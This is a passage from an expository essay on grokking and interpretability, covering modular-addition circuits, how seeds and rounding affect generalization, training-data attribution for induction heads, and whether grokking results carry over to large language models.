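With the same task and the same share of the table, changing the architecture can shift a network from one procedure to the other. Zhong and colleagues report that changing the starting weights can too. Networks can also solve the task in other ways. Only 34% of the one-layer networks that solved it arranged the numbers in circles, and the share was 6% to 12% for networks with two to four layers. Others arranged the numbers along lines or three-dimensional curves, and researchers have not yet explained how those networks add.

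### One procedure or two

In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) argue that the clock and the pizza are the same algorithm. They downloaded a clock network and a pizza network that Zhong and colleagues had published, grouped the neurons by frequency, and looked at the inputs to each group. If a network had already added the angles before this point, the inputs would form a circle. In both networks, the inputs formed a filled disc, which is what midpoints form. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that the clock is possible in theory but does not arise in ordinary training.

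They also prove when to expect a disc. Each neuron receives a wave in a plus a wave in b. The inputs form a disc if the two waves in each neuron have the same offset, and a torus (the surface of a doughnut) if the offsets are independent. The torus keeps the angle of a and the angle of b separate. They found it in networks that receive a and b side by side instead of added together.

If they are right, the middle of the circuit that Nanda and colleagues described needs correcting, because the multiplication would happen in the ReLU neurons and not before them. The circles at the input and the cosines in the output are not in dispute. The two published networks still differ in their final scores. Zhong and colleagues measured how much the right answer's score depends on the distance between the inputs, on a scale from 0 (entirely) to 1 (not at all), and found 0.17 for the pizza network and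 0.85 for the clock. Two networks can evidently start from the same disc and process it differently afterwards. Whether they count as having one circuit or two depends partly on how finely one classifies circuits.

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* puts clocks, pizzas and plain networks without attention in one family. According to the paper, they all use a small number of frequencies. At each frequency, different neurons respond to different groups of neighboring answers, and the right answer is the one that all the active groups share. This family is broad, but it excludes lookup tables.

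### Which frequencies

Networks within the family can use different frequencies. In *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking*, Prakash and Martin (2026) trained a network on addition modulo 113 for another purpose. The network's three strongest frequencies were 6, 16 and 49, none of which is among the five that Nanda and colleagues found for the same table.

The full table can't favor one frequency over another. Multiplying every number in it by 2, modulo 113, only reorders its lines, because 2a + 2b = 2(a + b). But a wave that had frequency 14 before the multiplication has a different frequency after it. Because 113 is prime, multiplying by a suitable number turns any frequency into any other. The network receives the numbers as arbitrary symbols, so it has no other way to tell the frequencies apart.

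Almost any handful of frequencies will do, too. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm* proves that if a network uses m frequencies chosen at random, with equal strength, then the right answer beats every other by more than a share δ of its own score, with probability at least ρ, as long as

m > (2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1)

where n is the modulus. For n = 113, a lead of a tenth (δ = 0.1) and a probability of 90%, six random frequencies are enough. For a modulus ten times as large, eight are enough. There are 56 different frequencies modulo 113 and about 3.8 million ways to choose five of them, so the data leaves a very large number of workable circuits open.

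A random part of the table is not perfectly symmetric, so the cells in a training set might slightly favor some frequencies. The seed is a more obvious influence because it sets the starting weights, which favor some frequencies from the start. In *Cross-Trajectory Chimera Interventions Reveal Dissociable Roles of Weight Magnitude and Direction*, Truong (2026) trained networks from 32 seeds each on addition and multiplication modulo 59, using half of the table. Truong then compared how strongly the networks' input layers used each frequency, scoring each pair from 0 for no overlap to 1 for the same profile. No two seeds scored above 0.9, and the average was about 0.2. Truong doesn't say whether every seed trained on the same half of the table, so the choice of cells may account for some of the variation.

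### Swapping the size and direction of the weights

Truong also asked which part of a half-trained network determines its eventual frequencies. A network's weights form a vector whose length is the weight norm and whose direction depends on the sizes of the weights relative to one another. Truong took pairs of networks that had not yet generalized, combined one network's direction with the other's length, and continued training. Each task had ten pairs, and no seed appeared in more than one pair.

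In all 40 of these recombinations, the final frequencies were closer to those of the network that supplied the direction. The direction fixes everything about the weights except their overall scale, so each recombined network is a rescaled copy of the one that supplied its direction. The result therefore mainly shows that rescaling a network at this stage doesn't change which circuit it ends up with.

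When Truong turned a network's weights by the same angle toward a random direction instead of toward the donor, the final frequencies resembled neither parent in particular. When Truong turned the weights only part of the way toward the donor, keeping their length fixed, networks usually kept their own frequencies up to some point and then switched to the donor's, rather than blending the two. On average, more than 80% of the change fell within a single step of the measurement.

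That point depended on which network received the new direction. On addition, networks with a high weight norm switched after 24% to 30% of the turn, while those with a low norm switched only after 64% to 89%. On multiplication, the ranges were 24% to 44% and 68% to 86%. Replacing the optimizer's stored history with either parent's hardly changed these results. But the low-norm networks were also closer to generalizing, and Truong had chosen pairs whose norms were far apart. The norm may therefore only indicate how far a network has progressed toward its own circuit.

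The effect on the delay was weaker. Giving a network another network's weight norm moved its time of generalization about 30% of the way toward the other network's, and this effect disappeared when Truong changed the norm of only one group of layers at a time. Weight norm therefore explains some of the timing in these runs, but the direction of a network's weights before it generalizes largely determines which frequencies it learns. Truong read the frequencies only from the input layer, so two networks that match there might still differ in later layers.

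### Counting how often networks generalize

Seeds can also affect whether a network generalizes at all. In *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile*, Ootani (2026) studied this using a transformer with only 11,856 weights, small enough to train hundreds of times. After initial training on a little web text, the network did no better than chance on standard language tests. Ootani then trained it on modular arithmetic with single-digit numbers and measured the share of runs that succeeded, using ten or more seeds for the main conditions. The seeds changed the choice and order of training examples, but every run started from the same weights.

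A run counted as grokking if its accuracy on unseen examples ever reached 70%. This criterion doesn't require generalization to be delayed, and in fact the network fitted its training examples only shortly before it generalized. The results therefore measure only whether the network generalized. For simple addition, the 70% threshold is also rather low. There are only 100 pairs of digits, and the network trained on 80 of them in one of the main experiments. A network that had memorized those 80 and knew only that a + b equals b + a would get about 73% of the other 20 right.

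The harder tasks combine four digits, which gives 10,000 possible questions, and Ootani tested every network on the same 1,000 of them. Networks went from almost never succeeding to almost always succeeding within a fairly narrow range of coverage. This range shifted to higher coverage for larger moduli, which have more possible answers. In small pilot runs, a·b + c·d needed about 10% coverage modulo 7 but between 20% and 40% modulo 10. The runs with ten seeds each show the same pattern.

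| Task | Modulus | Successes with 2,000 examples | Successes with 3,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| a·b + c·d | 8 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| a·b + c·d | 10 | 4 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| (a+b)·(c+d) | 8 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| (a+b)·(c+d) | 10 | 3 of 10 | 9 of 10 |

Ootani concludes that the number of possible answers matters more than the structure of the task. With three digits instead of four and 60% coverage, all runs succeeded for moduli up to 8, half for modulus 9 and three in ten for modulus 10. But a smaller modulus makes some inputs equivalent. Modulo 7, the digits 7, 8 and 9 behave like 0, 1 and 2, so the 10,000 four-digit questions amount to only 2,401 different ones. This duplication, rather than the number of answers, may explain the lower threshold. Neither explanation fits every result, because at 30% coverage no run succeeded for modulus 5 and all did for modulus 6.

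Weight decay made at least as much difference as these changes in the data. Of the runs on simple addition modulo 10, all with 80 training examples, 20% succeeded without weight decay, 90% with a weight decay of 0.1, and none with 1.0.

### A change in rounding

In Ootani's cleanest experiment, only the number of processor threads changed. The data, the order of the examples, the starting weights and the intended calculation were all identical. A computer that splits a sum over several threads adds the numbers in a different order, and because it rounds as it goes, the order slightly affects the result. For example, in standard double precision, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6.

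Ootani trained the network on simple addition with 300 seeds, once with one thread and once with four. For 49 seeds, one run succeeded and the other failed. With seed 57, accuracy on unseen pairs was 80% with one thread and zero with four. With seed 132, it was 25% with one thread and 100% with four. The total number of successes changed little, from 74 with one thread to 81 with four. The 95% confidence interval for the difference in success rate runs from 2.2 percentage points in favor of one thread to 6.9 in favor of four, so the effect on the rate could be small but not large. Switching from a CPU to a GPU, with more weight decay, changed the outcome for 19 of 100 seeds, but the total successes were nearly equal, at 86 and 85.

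The low threshold probably doesn't explain these reversals. Ootani repeated the count with thresholds of 60% and 80%, and between 45 and 62 of the 300 seeds still changed sides when the thread count changed. Four and sixteen threads gave exactly the same results, and in the case Ootani checked, every weight matched to the last digit. So the training is deterministic but extremely sensitive to tiny differences.

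This nearly misled Ootani. In early runs, changing the thread count appeared to cut success from 95% to 55%, and using a GPU appeared to cut it from 95% to 45%. Both effects disappeared when Ootani compared the conditions over many seeds. The network also appeared unable to learn a·b + c·d modulo 10, but it had failed with all ten seeds at about 8% coverage because it needed more examples.

### The same number of examples, spent differently

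Ootani also compared two ways of using 160 examples to learn a·b + c·d modulo 10. One was to train a single network on 160 complete questions, which is 1.6% of the 10,000 possible questions. The other was to train a pipeline of two networks, one on 80 products and the other on 80 sums, which is 80% of each table. With a weight decay of 0.1, the pipeline passed the 70% threshold with all ten seeds and averaged 89%, while the single network passed with none and averaged 21%.

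The products and sums also give the pipeline information about the intermediate steps, which might explain its advantage. To check, Ootani trained the single network on the same 160 questions but had it write out both products before its answer. It still failed with all ten seeds, so information about the steps was not enough at such low coverage.

However, it is unclear whether the pipeline succeeded by generalizing. With one seed, it got 97% of questions right when the adding network had seen the required sum in training, and 10% when it hadn't. That adding network had memorized its table. But the multiplying network, which had seen only 80 of its 100 products, must have generalized to most of the rest, because the pipeline could reach 97% only if the multiplying network was almost always right. The 10 of 10 result is therefore good evidence that coverage affects accuracy, but much weaker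 evidence about which circuits formed.

### Training for too long

The outcome also depends on when training stops. Prakash and Martin kept training networks on the same data long after they had generalized, and accuracy on unseen examples eventually fell again, which they call "anti-grokking". On addition modulo 113, average test accuracy dropped from 97% to 68%, while training accuracy stayed at 100%. For a network trained on 1,000 images of handwritten digits, test accuracy peaked after about a million updates and fell to about 50% by ten million. Both final accuracies are well above chance, which is below 1% for the addition task and about 10% for the digits, although the paper's abstract describes a collapse to chance.

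This differs from ungrokking, in which Varma and colleagues removed most of the examples. Their theory doesn't cover the run on digits, because Prakash and Martin used no weight decay there. When Prakash and Martin added weight decay, accuracy dropped only slightly.

In one addition network that Prakash and Martin analyzed closely, test accuracy fell from 100% to 60%. The strongest frequencies remained the same but stood out much less. The largest entry in the input layer's frequency profile fell from 22% of the total to 2%. The circuit seems to have been drowned out rather than replaced by another of the same kind. They also found a few abnormally large weights in the collapsed digit network, which may be the cause of the collapse or another symptom.

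The same network may generalize at one million updates and fail at ten million, so data experiments that test whether a network generalizes need to report the range of updates over which the result holds.

### "Interventional" instead of "causal"

Because many things besides the data affect the outcome, researchers need to be careful about what they call a cause. Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026) changed their wording for this reason in *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation*. They trained one-layer transformers on 20% of the addition table modulo 97. With the same settings, runs with five different seeds generalized after 9,200 to 26,500 updates. The researchers wanted to find something inside the network to explain the timing.

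Their candidate is the spectral entropy of the values that the network computes just before its output. These values vary from one input to another along many directions. If p_k is the share of the variation along direction k, and d is the number of directions, then

spectral entropy = −(sum of p_k × log p_k) / log d

This measure is 1 when the variation is spread evenly over all directions and 0 when it all lies along one. In all ten runs, the measure dropped before the network generalized, on average about 1,000 updates earlier.

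To test whether the drop in entropy matters, Truong and colleagues kept the entropy artificially high by replacing a tenth of each example's internal values with those of another example at every update. Networks then generalized about 5,000 updates later on average. When the researchers also kept the weight norm on its usual course, the delay grew to about 8,300 updates, and 28 of 30 runs generalized. They called this evidence causal in earlier versions of the paper, but now call it interventional. They explain that the mixing may have had side effects they didn't measure, such as changing the gradients or the optimizer's running averages, and that these could have caused the delay on their own. One of the paper's propositions still calls the drop in entropy the "primary causal driver" of generalization.

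The researchers worry that the intervention is confounded, which seems justified. A more obvious side effect than the ones they list is that mixing in values from another question adds misleading information to every example, which would probably slow learning regardless of any change in entropy. They also found that a network without attention lost most of its spectral entropy but never generalized, so a drop in entropy is not enough by itself to produce generalization.

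Truong and colleagues require too much of a causal claim when they ask for control over every other variable that changes during training. Woodward requires less, since changes on the path from cause to effect don't confound an experiment. For instance, changing the training set must alter the gradients, because that is how it affects the network.

### A cause that changes the odds

These results suggest an objection to the whole project of explaining circuits by their training data. If 300 identical training sets can produce success on one setting and failure on another, and no two seeds produce the same frequencies, then perhaps the data doesn't cause the circuit. The data may be only raw material, and the seed, the architecture and even the rounding may determine which circuit forms.

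A cause can make its effect more likely without guaranteeing it, contrary to what the objection assumes. A drug that raises the recovery rate from 30% to 70% causes recoveries, even though some treated patients stay ill and some untreated ones get better. Woodward's definition allows for this if the outcome Y is the probability of recovery. For a network, Y can be the share of seeds that generalize under given settings, and changing the data changes that share. On a·b + c·d modulo 10, going from 2,000 to 3,000 examples raised it from 4 in 10 to 10 in 10. Chance alone would produce a gap this large about 1% of the time. Changing the thread count altered many individual outcomes but had no detectable effect on the share.

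The training data also affects which family of circuits is likely to form. Training on a table of sums makes a circuit built from waves likely. Training on XOR led to patterns of plus and minus ones instead, and training on random labels leaves no rule to find. The architecture and the seed largely determine which member of a family the network learns. The probability of each family also depends on where the network starts, as the ungrokking experiments showed.

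The objection does hold for claims about single runs. In Ootani's experiment, rounding alone reversed the outcome for about one seed in six, and changing the training set disturbs the calculation far more than rounding does. Comparing single runs on two datasets therefore proves little about whether or when a network generalizes.

For now, it is also evidence against the claim that the data favors particular frequencies. The full addition table can't favor any of them, but a given half of it might. One could test this by training networks from many seeds on each of two fixed halves and comparing how often each frequency appears.

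## Tracing circuits to individual training examples

None of the experiments so far identifies which training examples a circuit came from. Training-data attribution tries to do this by estimating how much individual examples contributed to a model's behavior or internal parts. Researchers have used it on a grokking network and on small language models, and they have tested the language-model estimates by retraining.

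### The influence of one example

An update that lowers the loss on one training example also changes the loss on other questions. The gradient of a loss is a list that gives, for each weight, how fast the loss rises as that weight increases. For a small update on a training example z, the loss on a test question falls by about

influence of z = learning rate × (gradient of the loss on z) · (gradient of the loss on the test question)

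where the dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes a method called TracIn, which adds up such products over several saved stages of training.

The two-weight model trained on 1 + 1 = 2 is small enough to check this by hand. Its starting weights are −1 and 1, and we take half the squared error as its loss. For 1 + 1 it outputs 0, which is 2 too low, so the gradient is (−2, −2). For 3 + 1 it outputs −2, which is 6 too low, so the gradient is (−18, −6). The dot product of the two gradients is 36 + 12 = 48. At a learning rate of 0.01, the formula predicts that one update on 1 + 1 lowers the loss on 3 + 1 by 0.48, and the actual drop is 0.477. Influence can also be negative. For −1 + 3 the model outputs 4, the dot product with the gradient for 1 + 1 is −8, and the same update makes the output slightly worse.

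The formula describes a single update. Removing an example from training also changes every later update, so the effect of removing it on the finished network is much harder to predict. The direct test is to retrain without the example and compare the two networks, which *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (2026) calls the "conceptual gold standard". Retraining without the example is an intervention in Woodward's sense, whereas an influence score is only a prediction of its result.

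Retraining takes a lot of compute, and even networks trained on the same data differ. According to *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022), the number of retrained networks needed grows with the inverse square of the allowed error, so halving the error takes four times as many networks. According to *Generalized Group Data Attribution* (2024), leaving out one example among billions is unlikely to change a model detectably. Researchers therefore usually test groups of examples that a scoring method ranks highly. In *Under the Influence* (2026), Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues checked several of these methods by retraining small language models on controlled data. The top-ranked examples were relevant on average, but they did not always have the property under study.

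### Dividing up a prediction

Eichin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *ExPLAIND*, divide a trained network's output among its causes instead of predicting what a removal would do. The final output is the initial output plus all the changes made during training, and those changes add up weight by weight and example by example:

final output = initial output + sum over steps, weights and examples of (how strongly the output depends on the weight) × (how far the example moved the weight) + a similar sum for weight decay

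In the two-weight model, training on 1 + 1 without weight decay raises each weight by 1, which changes the model's answer for 3 + 1 from −2 to 2. The first weight contributes 3 of this increase of 4, and the second contributes 1. With more training examples, the method would also divide each weight's contribution among the examples.

The output's dependence on a weight changes during an update, so Eichin and colleagues average it over points within each update. They applied the method to a transformer that grokked addition modulo 113. The sums reproduced all of the network's predictions with 100 points per update, but only 75% with 10 points.

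This network trained on 4,000 sums, with each pair of numbers in only one order. It had memorized them by about step 800 and reached 100% test accuracy at step 1,939. After memorization, the influence of training examples on test predictions through the output layer formed a striped pattern. At first, an example strongly influenced predictions on questions whose answers differed from its own by a multiple of about 2. This spacing then grew, and late in training a single cosine that repeats every 113 answers described most of the similarity between the influence scores of different predictions.

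This pattern fits the circles that Nanda and colleagues found in the weights, but it is weak evidence that particular examples caused them to form. Influence scores depend on gradients, which depend on the circuit already in the network. Once a network represents answers as waves, examples with related answers push its weights in related directions, so the pattern could result from the existing circuit as much as it reflects how the circuit formed.

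Eichin and colleagues also copied the trained network's attention layer and the first of the two linear layers after it into a new network whose other weights were random. The new network generalized within 200 steps and never went through a memorization phase. Copying the attention layer alone also worked, and so did copying layers from earlier in training, though final accuracy was then slightly lower. This is good evidence that the middle layers contain most of what took so long to learn. But because the researchers changed the starting weights and kept the training examples the same, the experiment doesn't show which examples were responsible for that learning.

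Eichin and colleagues write that ExPLAIND is "not designed to provide causal explanations", but they did try the retraining test on two image tasks. For pictures of cats and dogs, they retrained a network on random halves of its data and compared the outputs with those the influence scores predicted. The correlation was 0.06, where 1 would be perfect. Two established methods, including TracIn, reached 0.05. The researchers point out that their scores describe one run, while the test measures what happens on average.

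An exact division of credit can also fail this test for a more basic reason, which is that training examples can be redundant. Suppose the two-weight model trains on two copies of 1 + 1 = 2. Each copy contributes half of the change in the weights, so each gets half of the credit for the new answer to 3 + 1. But if a researcher leaves one copy out, training on the other still produces the same weights and the same answer.

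### Which text speeds up an induction head

An attention layer in a transformer consists of several *heads*, each of which selects earlier words to draw information from. An *induction head* continues repeated text. Suppose an article mentions Zelda Quigley, and "Zelda" appears again a page later. A head in an earlier layer has already marked each word with the one before it, so "Quigley" is marked as following "Zelda". The induction head finds that mark and makes "Quigley" more likely as the next word. This works for names that never appeared in training. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) defines induction heads as heads that continue repeated sequences of random tokens (words or pieces of words).

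Induction heads form quite abruptly, early in training. Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, looked for the training text behind them in the four smallest models of the open Pythia family, which have 14 to 160 million weights. They used this score:

influence of z on the head = −(gradient of the loss on z) · H⁻¹ (gradient of f)

Here f measures how much the head favors the right token when random sequences repeat, and it replaces the loss on a test question. The minus sign is there because a helpful update lowers the loss but raises f. The gradients include only the head's own weights. H describes how sharply the loss curves in each direction, and its inverse gives more importance to directions in which the loss is nearly flat.

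For each model, Chen and colleagues scored every training example from the period in which the head formed. In the smallest model, this was about a million examples, from steps 1,000 to 1,999. They then retrained the model, either ignoring roughly the top-ranked tenth of the examples or inserting extra copies of top-ranked examples, at step 900 in the smallest model. Ignoring the examples delayed or weakened the head during this period, and repeating them made it form sooner. Ignoring or repeating the same number of random examples had little effect.

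The exact figures they report are for a follow-up experiment. They had a language model extract patterns from the smallest model's 2,000 top-ranked examples and write programs to generate new ones. They inserted the new examples into the training of all four models. At the end of the period, they measured the share of the head's attention that went to the right place.

| Model size (weights) | Ordinary training | With generated examples | Change |
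|---|---|---|---|
| 14 million | 0.432 | 0.485 | +12.3% |
| 31 million | 0.472 | 0.523 | +10.8% |
| 70 million | 0.304 | 0.352 | +15.8% |
| 160 million | 0.508 | 0.558 | +9.8% |

Some of the smallest model's gain may come from extra training on text of any kind, since the 100,000 inserted examples amount to nearly 100 updates. This explanation is less plausible for the other three models, where the insertions amount to only 10 to 20 updates.

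Many of the top-ranked examples are highly repetitive, such as XML files, database records, LaTeX and gibberish. Deleting them therefore changes the mix of the training text, and a random deletion of the same size doesn't control for that. Chen and colleagues partly address this by adding text with the same repeated pairs and triples of tokens, matched for subject area and unpredictability. This text had less effect than the top-ranked examples, so the ranking reflects more than simple repetition.

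The heads ended up about equally strong with or without the chosen examples. The examples affected when the head formed much more than whether it did, so Chen and colleagues go too far in saying that the deletions show the examples to be necessary for the circuit. The head kept getting stronger even when the researchers ignored a random 95% of the examples in the period. Top-ranked examples from earlier or later in training also worked about as well as those from the moment of the jump.

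There is slight evidence of an effect on which heads perform the computation. In the smallest model, individual heads' scores changed by no more than about 0.1. In the largest, one head's score fell by 0.26 while others rose, possibly because they now performed its function. That would change the circuit's location more than its procedure.

*What Survives the Reset* (2026) reports a transplant result consistent with this. Copying an induction circuit into an otherwise random language model gave it about 80% of the benefit of copying the whole donor model, measured after 30 million words of training. But even the benefit of copying the whole donor was temporary, evidently because training on ordinary text eventually builds what the transplant supplies. With the whole donor copied, perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, was 45% lower than with a random start after 10 million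 words, but only 1% lower after 300 million.

### Two rocks and one bottle

An effect is *overdetermined* when it has several causes, each sufficient on its own. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) uses a standard philosophical example to show how overdetermination can lead researchers to miss the causes of a network's behavior. Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment, and either rock would have broken it. The bottle would still have broken without Suzy's rock or without Billy's, so a test that removes one rock at a time finds that neither broke it.

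Mueller writes about the parts of a trained network, but training examples raise the same problem. *When Does Data Value Reduce to Class Balance?* (2026) proves that, in a simple model where any one example of a kind is enough, leaving out a single example has no effect, so every example gets a value of zero by this measure. The Shapley value, which averages what an example adds over every order in which the examples could arrive, divides the credit equally. That avoids the odd conclusion that nothing caused the effect, but the equal shares still don't predict the effect of removing an example.

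Mueller recommends testing combinations of causes, and adding causes as well as removing them. He also cautions that nobody has demonstrated this kind of overdetermination in large language models, where several causes usually add up and each makes a measurable difference. The Pythia results show some of both. The head's formation seems to be overdetermined, since many different subsets of the text are enough to produce it. But its timing is not overdetermined, because removing the top tenth of the text causes a delay. Many parts of the text contribute to the head, so removing some of them delays it without preventing it.

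If a circuit still forms after researchers remove some training examples, data may still be its cause, because other examples could have had the same effect. But researchers could explain away any failed removal this way. To make the claim testable, they have to specify what kind of example produces the circuit and then remove every example of that kind. Two groups have done roughly this for induction heads.

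### Removing every example of a kind

In *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025) trained 60 small transformers on text generated from the word-pair statistics of web pages. They varied the text's frequency, meaning how often a token reappears in the same passage, and its reliability, meaning how often a reappearing token is followed by the same token as the first time. Induction heads formed only when both were high enough, and reliability mattered more than twice as much in the formula they fitted to the results.

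The most informative comparison is between a frequency of 0.1 with a reliability of 0.9 and a frequency of 0.9 with a reliability of 0.1. Both produce the same number of repeated pairs, because the product is 0.09 in each case, but heads formed only in the first. The number of repeated pairs therefore can't be the whole cause. How often copying would give the wrong answer also matters.

Aoyama and colleagues also varied the share of natural text passages that contained a repeated pair. A higher share made the heads strengthen faster but had no clear effect on when they started to form. At a share of 30%, they did not form within the billion tokens of training.

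Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, trained a billion-weight model on real text. They left the text unchanged but did not train the model to predict any token that it could have copied from an earlier matching pair. These made up 31.7% of all tokens. As a control, they excluded the same number of randomly chosen tokens from prediction. After 5,000 updates, the ordinary model continued repeated random sequences correctly 93.7% of the time and the control 93.5%, compared with 13.3% when copyable tokens were excluded from prediction. By the end of training, 12 of the ordinary model's 128 heads had at some point scored above 80% for attending to the right token, compared with only one head in the model not trained to predict copyable tokens.

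The control rules out the number of tokens as the explanation. But the intervention both removed the reward for copying and actively discouraged it, because copying from an earlier pair always gave the wrong answer among the tokens that remained. In Aoyama and colleagues' terms, the reliability was zero. Six of the ten heads that attended most strongly to the right token made it less likely. A model whose training text contained no repeated tokens might behave differently.

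These experiments still support a more general form of the claim for induction heads. Reliable repetition in the text causes the heads to form, but almost no single example of repetition is necessary. Modular addition is similar, since many different random samples of the addition table lead to a generalizing circuit.

### Why the training history matters

Naomi Saphra, who studies how language models develop during training, argues that researchers can't properly explain a circuit by examining only the finished network. In The Gradient's *Interpretability Creationism* (2023), she compares such explanations to accounts of animals that ignore evolution. A trained network may contain a structure that, like a tailbone, was useful earlier or arose as a side effect. In an interview for Quanta Magazine's *To Understand AI, Watch How It Evolves* (2025), she distinguishes *how* a model works, which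 most researchers study, from *why* it works that way.

Her best example is neurons in image networks that respond strongly to a single class, such as cats. Networks performed better when researchers prevented these neurons from developing during training, even though the neurons look essential. She says experiments on a finished network can also mislead, because switching off a neuron may disrupt other parts connected to it, even if the neuron doesn't perform the function being studied.

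The grokking experiments largely support her view. Nanda and colleagues' finished network contains slightly harmful leftovers, which make more sense once one knows that it first memorized its training set. But Nanda and colleagues worked out how the network adds from its final weights alone, so its training history is needed mainly to explain why it has that circuit and not another.

An example's influence score depends on when in training someone measures it. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025) tracked how strongly repeated tokens influence one another while a small language model trained, and found that this influence rose sharply just after the induction heads began to form. A score from late in training therefore partly reflects a head that already exists.

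Saphra suggests that if a structure is responsible for an ability, the two should appear at the same time. This check is useful but limited, as induction heads show. They appear at about the same time as a sharp improvement in *in-context learning*, the ability to use information in the prompt, and many researchers took the heads to be its basis. Chen and colleagues found that this ability rose and fell with the heads when they added or removed top-ranked training examples, which they call direct causal evidence. But they measured the ability by how much better a model predicts tokens late in a passage than early ones, and Şahin and colleagues show that this kind of measure mostly reflects copying.

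They also tested their models on 34 tasks that require producing an answer instead of copying it, such as naming the capital of Egypt after seeing other countries with their capitals. The model trained without copyable tokens averaged 19.5%, close to the ordinary model's 20.6%. When no example in the prompt had the same answer as the question, the first model scored 22.1% and the ordinary model 15.1%. So the ability to copy and the ability to produce answers had appeared together without one depending on the other. Saphra warns that watching the training process can't settle such questions, because "causal claims require interventions".

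## Is grokking a misleading analogy for large models?

Researchers study grokking in tiny networks partly to learn about large language models. The phenomenon might carry over, so that large models also generalize long after fitting their training data. The theory that memorizing and generalizing circuits compete, and that the more efficient one wins, might also carry over. Or perhaps only the experimental method does, in which researchers change the training data, retrain over several seeds and see what the network learns instead. The objections to the analogy are strongest against the phenomenon and weakest against the method.

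### An edge case

In *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable*, Jeffares and van der Schaar (2025) classify grokking as an edge case, a surprising behavior that researchers can isolate and analyze but that rarely appears in practical applications. They argue that an explanation of grokking can be correct but of little use if it explains nothing else. They want researchers to use grokking to test broad theories of how networks learn, rather than treat it as a puzzle that needs its own solution.

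As evidence, they note that researchers mostly find grokking on small algorithmic datasets, and that the effect weakens as the dataset grows. Attempts to find it in realistic settings had failed when they wrote. Researchers have produced it on non-algorithmic data by greatly enlarging the initial weights, as Liu and colleagues did with handwritten digits.

There are some counterexamples. Singh and colleagues mention reports of grokking in image networks trained on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs. Networks that chain two facts have grokked on hundreds of thousands of examples, though the facts were invented. *To Grok Grokking* (2026) proves that grokking can occur in ridge regression, a linear method with a penalty on large weights, so it isn't peculiar to neural networks. But none of this shows that grokking matters when someone trains a useful model, and Jeffares and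 van der Schaar seem to be right on that point.

A blunter version of the objection is that grokking is an artifact of mediocre training settings. On this view, the settings lead the network to memorize first and provide only enough regularization for it to generalize much later. With better settings, it would generalize without the delay. Liu, Michaud and Tegmark almost removed the delay by keeping the weight norm small, and developers tune large models far more carefully than anyone tunes a network for modular addition.

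This is a good reason not to expect long delays in large models, but a much weaker reason to ignore the data experiments. A network that generalizes at once still has a circuit, and the data may still affect which one. When He et al. added more deductions to the training set, the network generalized without a long wait and appeared to form the same circuit as before. They conclude that training until a network groks may be necessary when relevant examples are scarce, but that with enough of them, training can stop once the network fits its training set.

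Jeffares and van der Schaar also cite Pope's (2023) worry that results from extremely simplified domains will be biased and won't hold in more realistic ones. This worry is more serious because it applies to the theory and the method too. In modular addition, a network can either learn the rule or store the answers, and storing them doesn't generalize at all. With a language model, people usually want to know which of several rules it learned, where all of them fit the training data but generalize differently. Few of the grokking experiments address that question. The closest are those in which the data may have changed the circuit without changing accuracy, such as He and colleagues' "fake grokking".

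Jeffares and van der Schaar do see some value in grokking research, which led to better measures of gradual progress inside networks and exposed a numerical weakness in a standard way of computing probabilities. They also point to later work in which a network kept improving on out-of-domain examples after its ordinary validation accuracy had leveled off. This form of delayed generalization could matter in practice because developers often stop training when validation accuracy levels off.

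### Thousands of passes or one

Small networks that grok train on the same few examples over and over. Power and colleagues' division network went through its training set more than 100,000 times in a million updates, and Nanda and colleagues' network needed about 10,000 passes. By contrast, pretraining, the long first stage in which a language model learns to predict text, usually takes about one pass through the data (Li, Fan and Zhou, 2025, *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*).

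The number of passes over the training data matters because memorizing an answer lowers the loss only if the same question comes up again. In a single pass over fresh text, every batch is new, so the loss on the next batch is a test on unseen examples. Grokking in the strict sense, where a model fits its training data long before it generalizes to more data of the same kind, is therefore impossible under these conditions.

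Some real training text does repeat, however. Quotations, license agreements and well-known facts recur many times, so a model could memorize some of them while still learning the patterns behind others. Developers may also repeat data more in future. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) argues that grokking is relevant because high-quality human text is running out, and that much longer training on the same data might take a model from memorization to understanding. This is a conjecture based on small algorithmic tasks, and repeating web text thousands of times might just as easily lead the model to memorize it.

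The lack of repetition in pretraining makes grokking less likely there, but it is only weak evidence against the theory. If each stored example takes up weight, memorizing billions of different passages should be very inefficient, so the theory would predict that general rules dominate early. The theory does have less to explain in pretraining, because a purely memorizing circuit never gets far enough ahead to need replacing.

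### Many circuits instead of two

In *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, Varma and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation that their theory relies on circuits falling into two clusters, memorizing and generalizing, with nothing in between. Test accuracy changes sharply because the network has no intermediate circuits to pass through.

Language modeling is unlikely to meet this condition. A model needs circuits for spelling, grammar, arithmetic and much else, and Varma and colleagues expect these to differ widely in efficiency and in how quickly they are learned. Efficiency is also harder to define, because none of these circuits can predict the whole training set correctly by itself. Weight norm may not be the only constraint. Circuits in a large network also compete for limited room in its activations and interfere with one another, so training could still favor another circuit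 over one that needs little weight.

A smooth loss curve is compatible with sharp changes in individual skills. Suppose a model learns a thousand small skills, each abruptly but at different times. Its average loss would fall smoothly, and nobody would see the jumps without testing the skills separately. So a smooth curve is not evidence against competition between circuits, but it isn't evidence for it either, because the same explanation could be given for any smooth curve.

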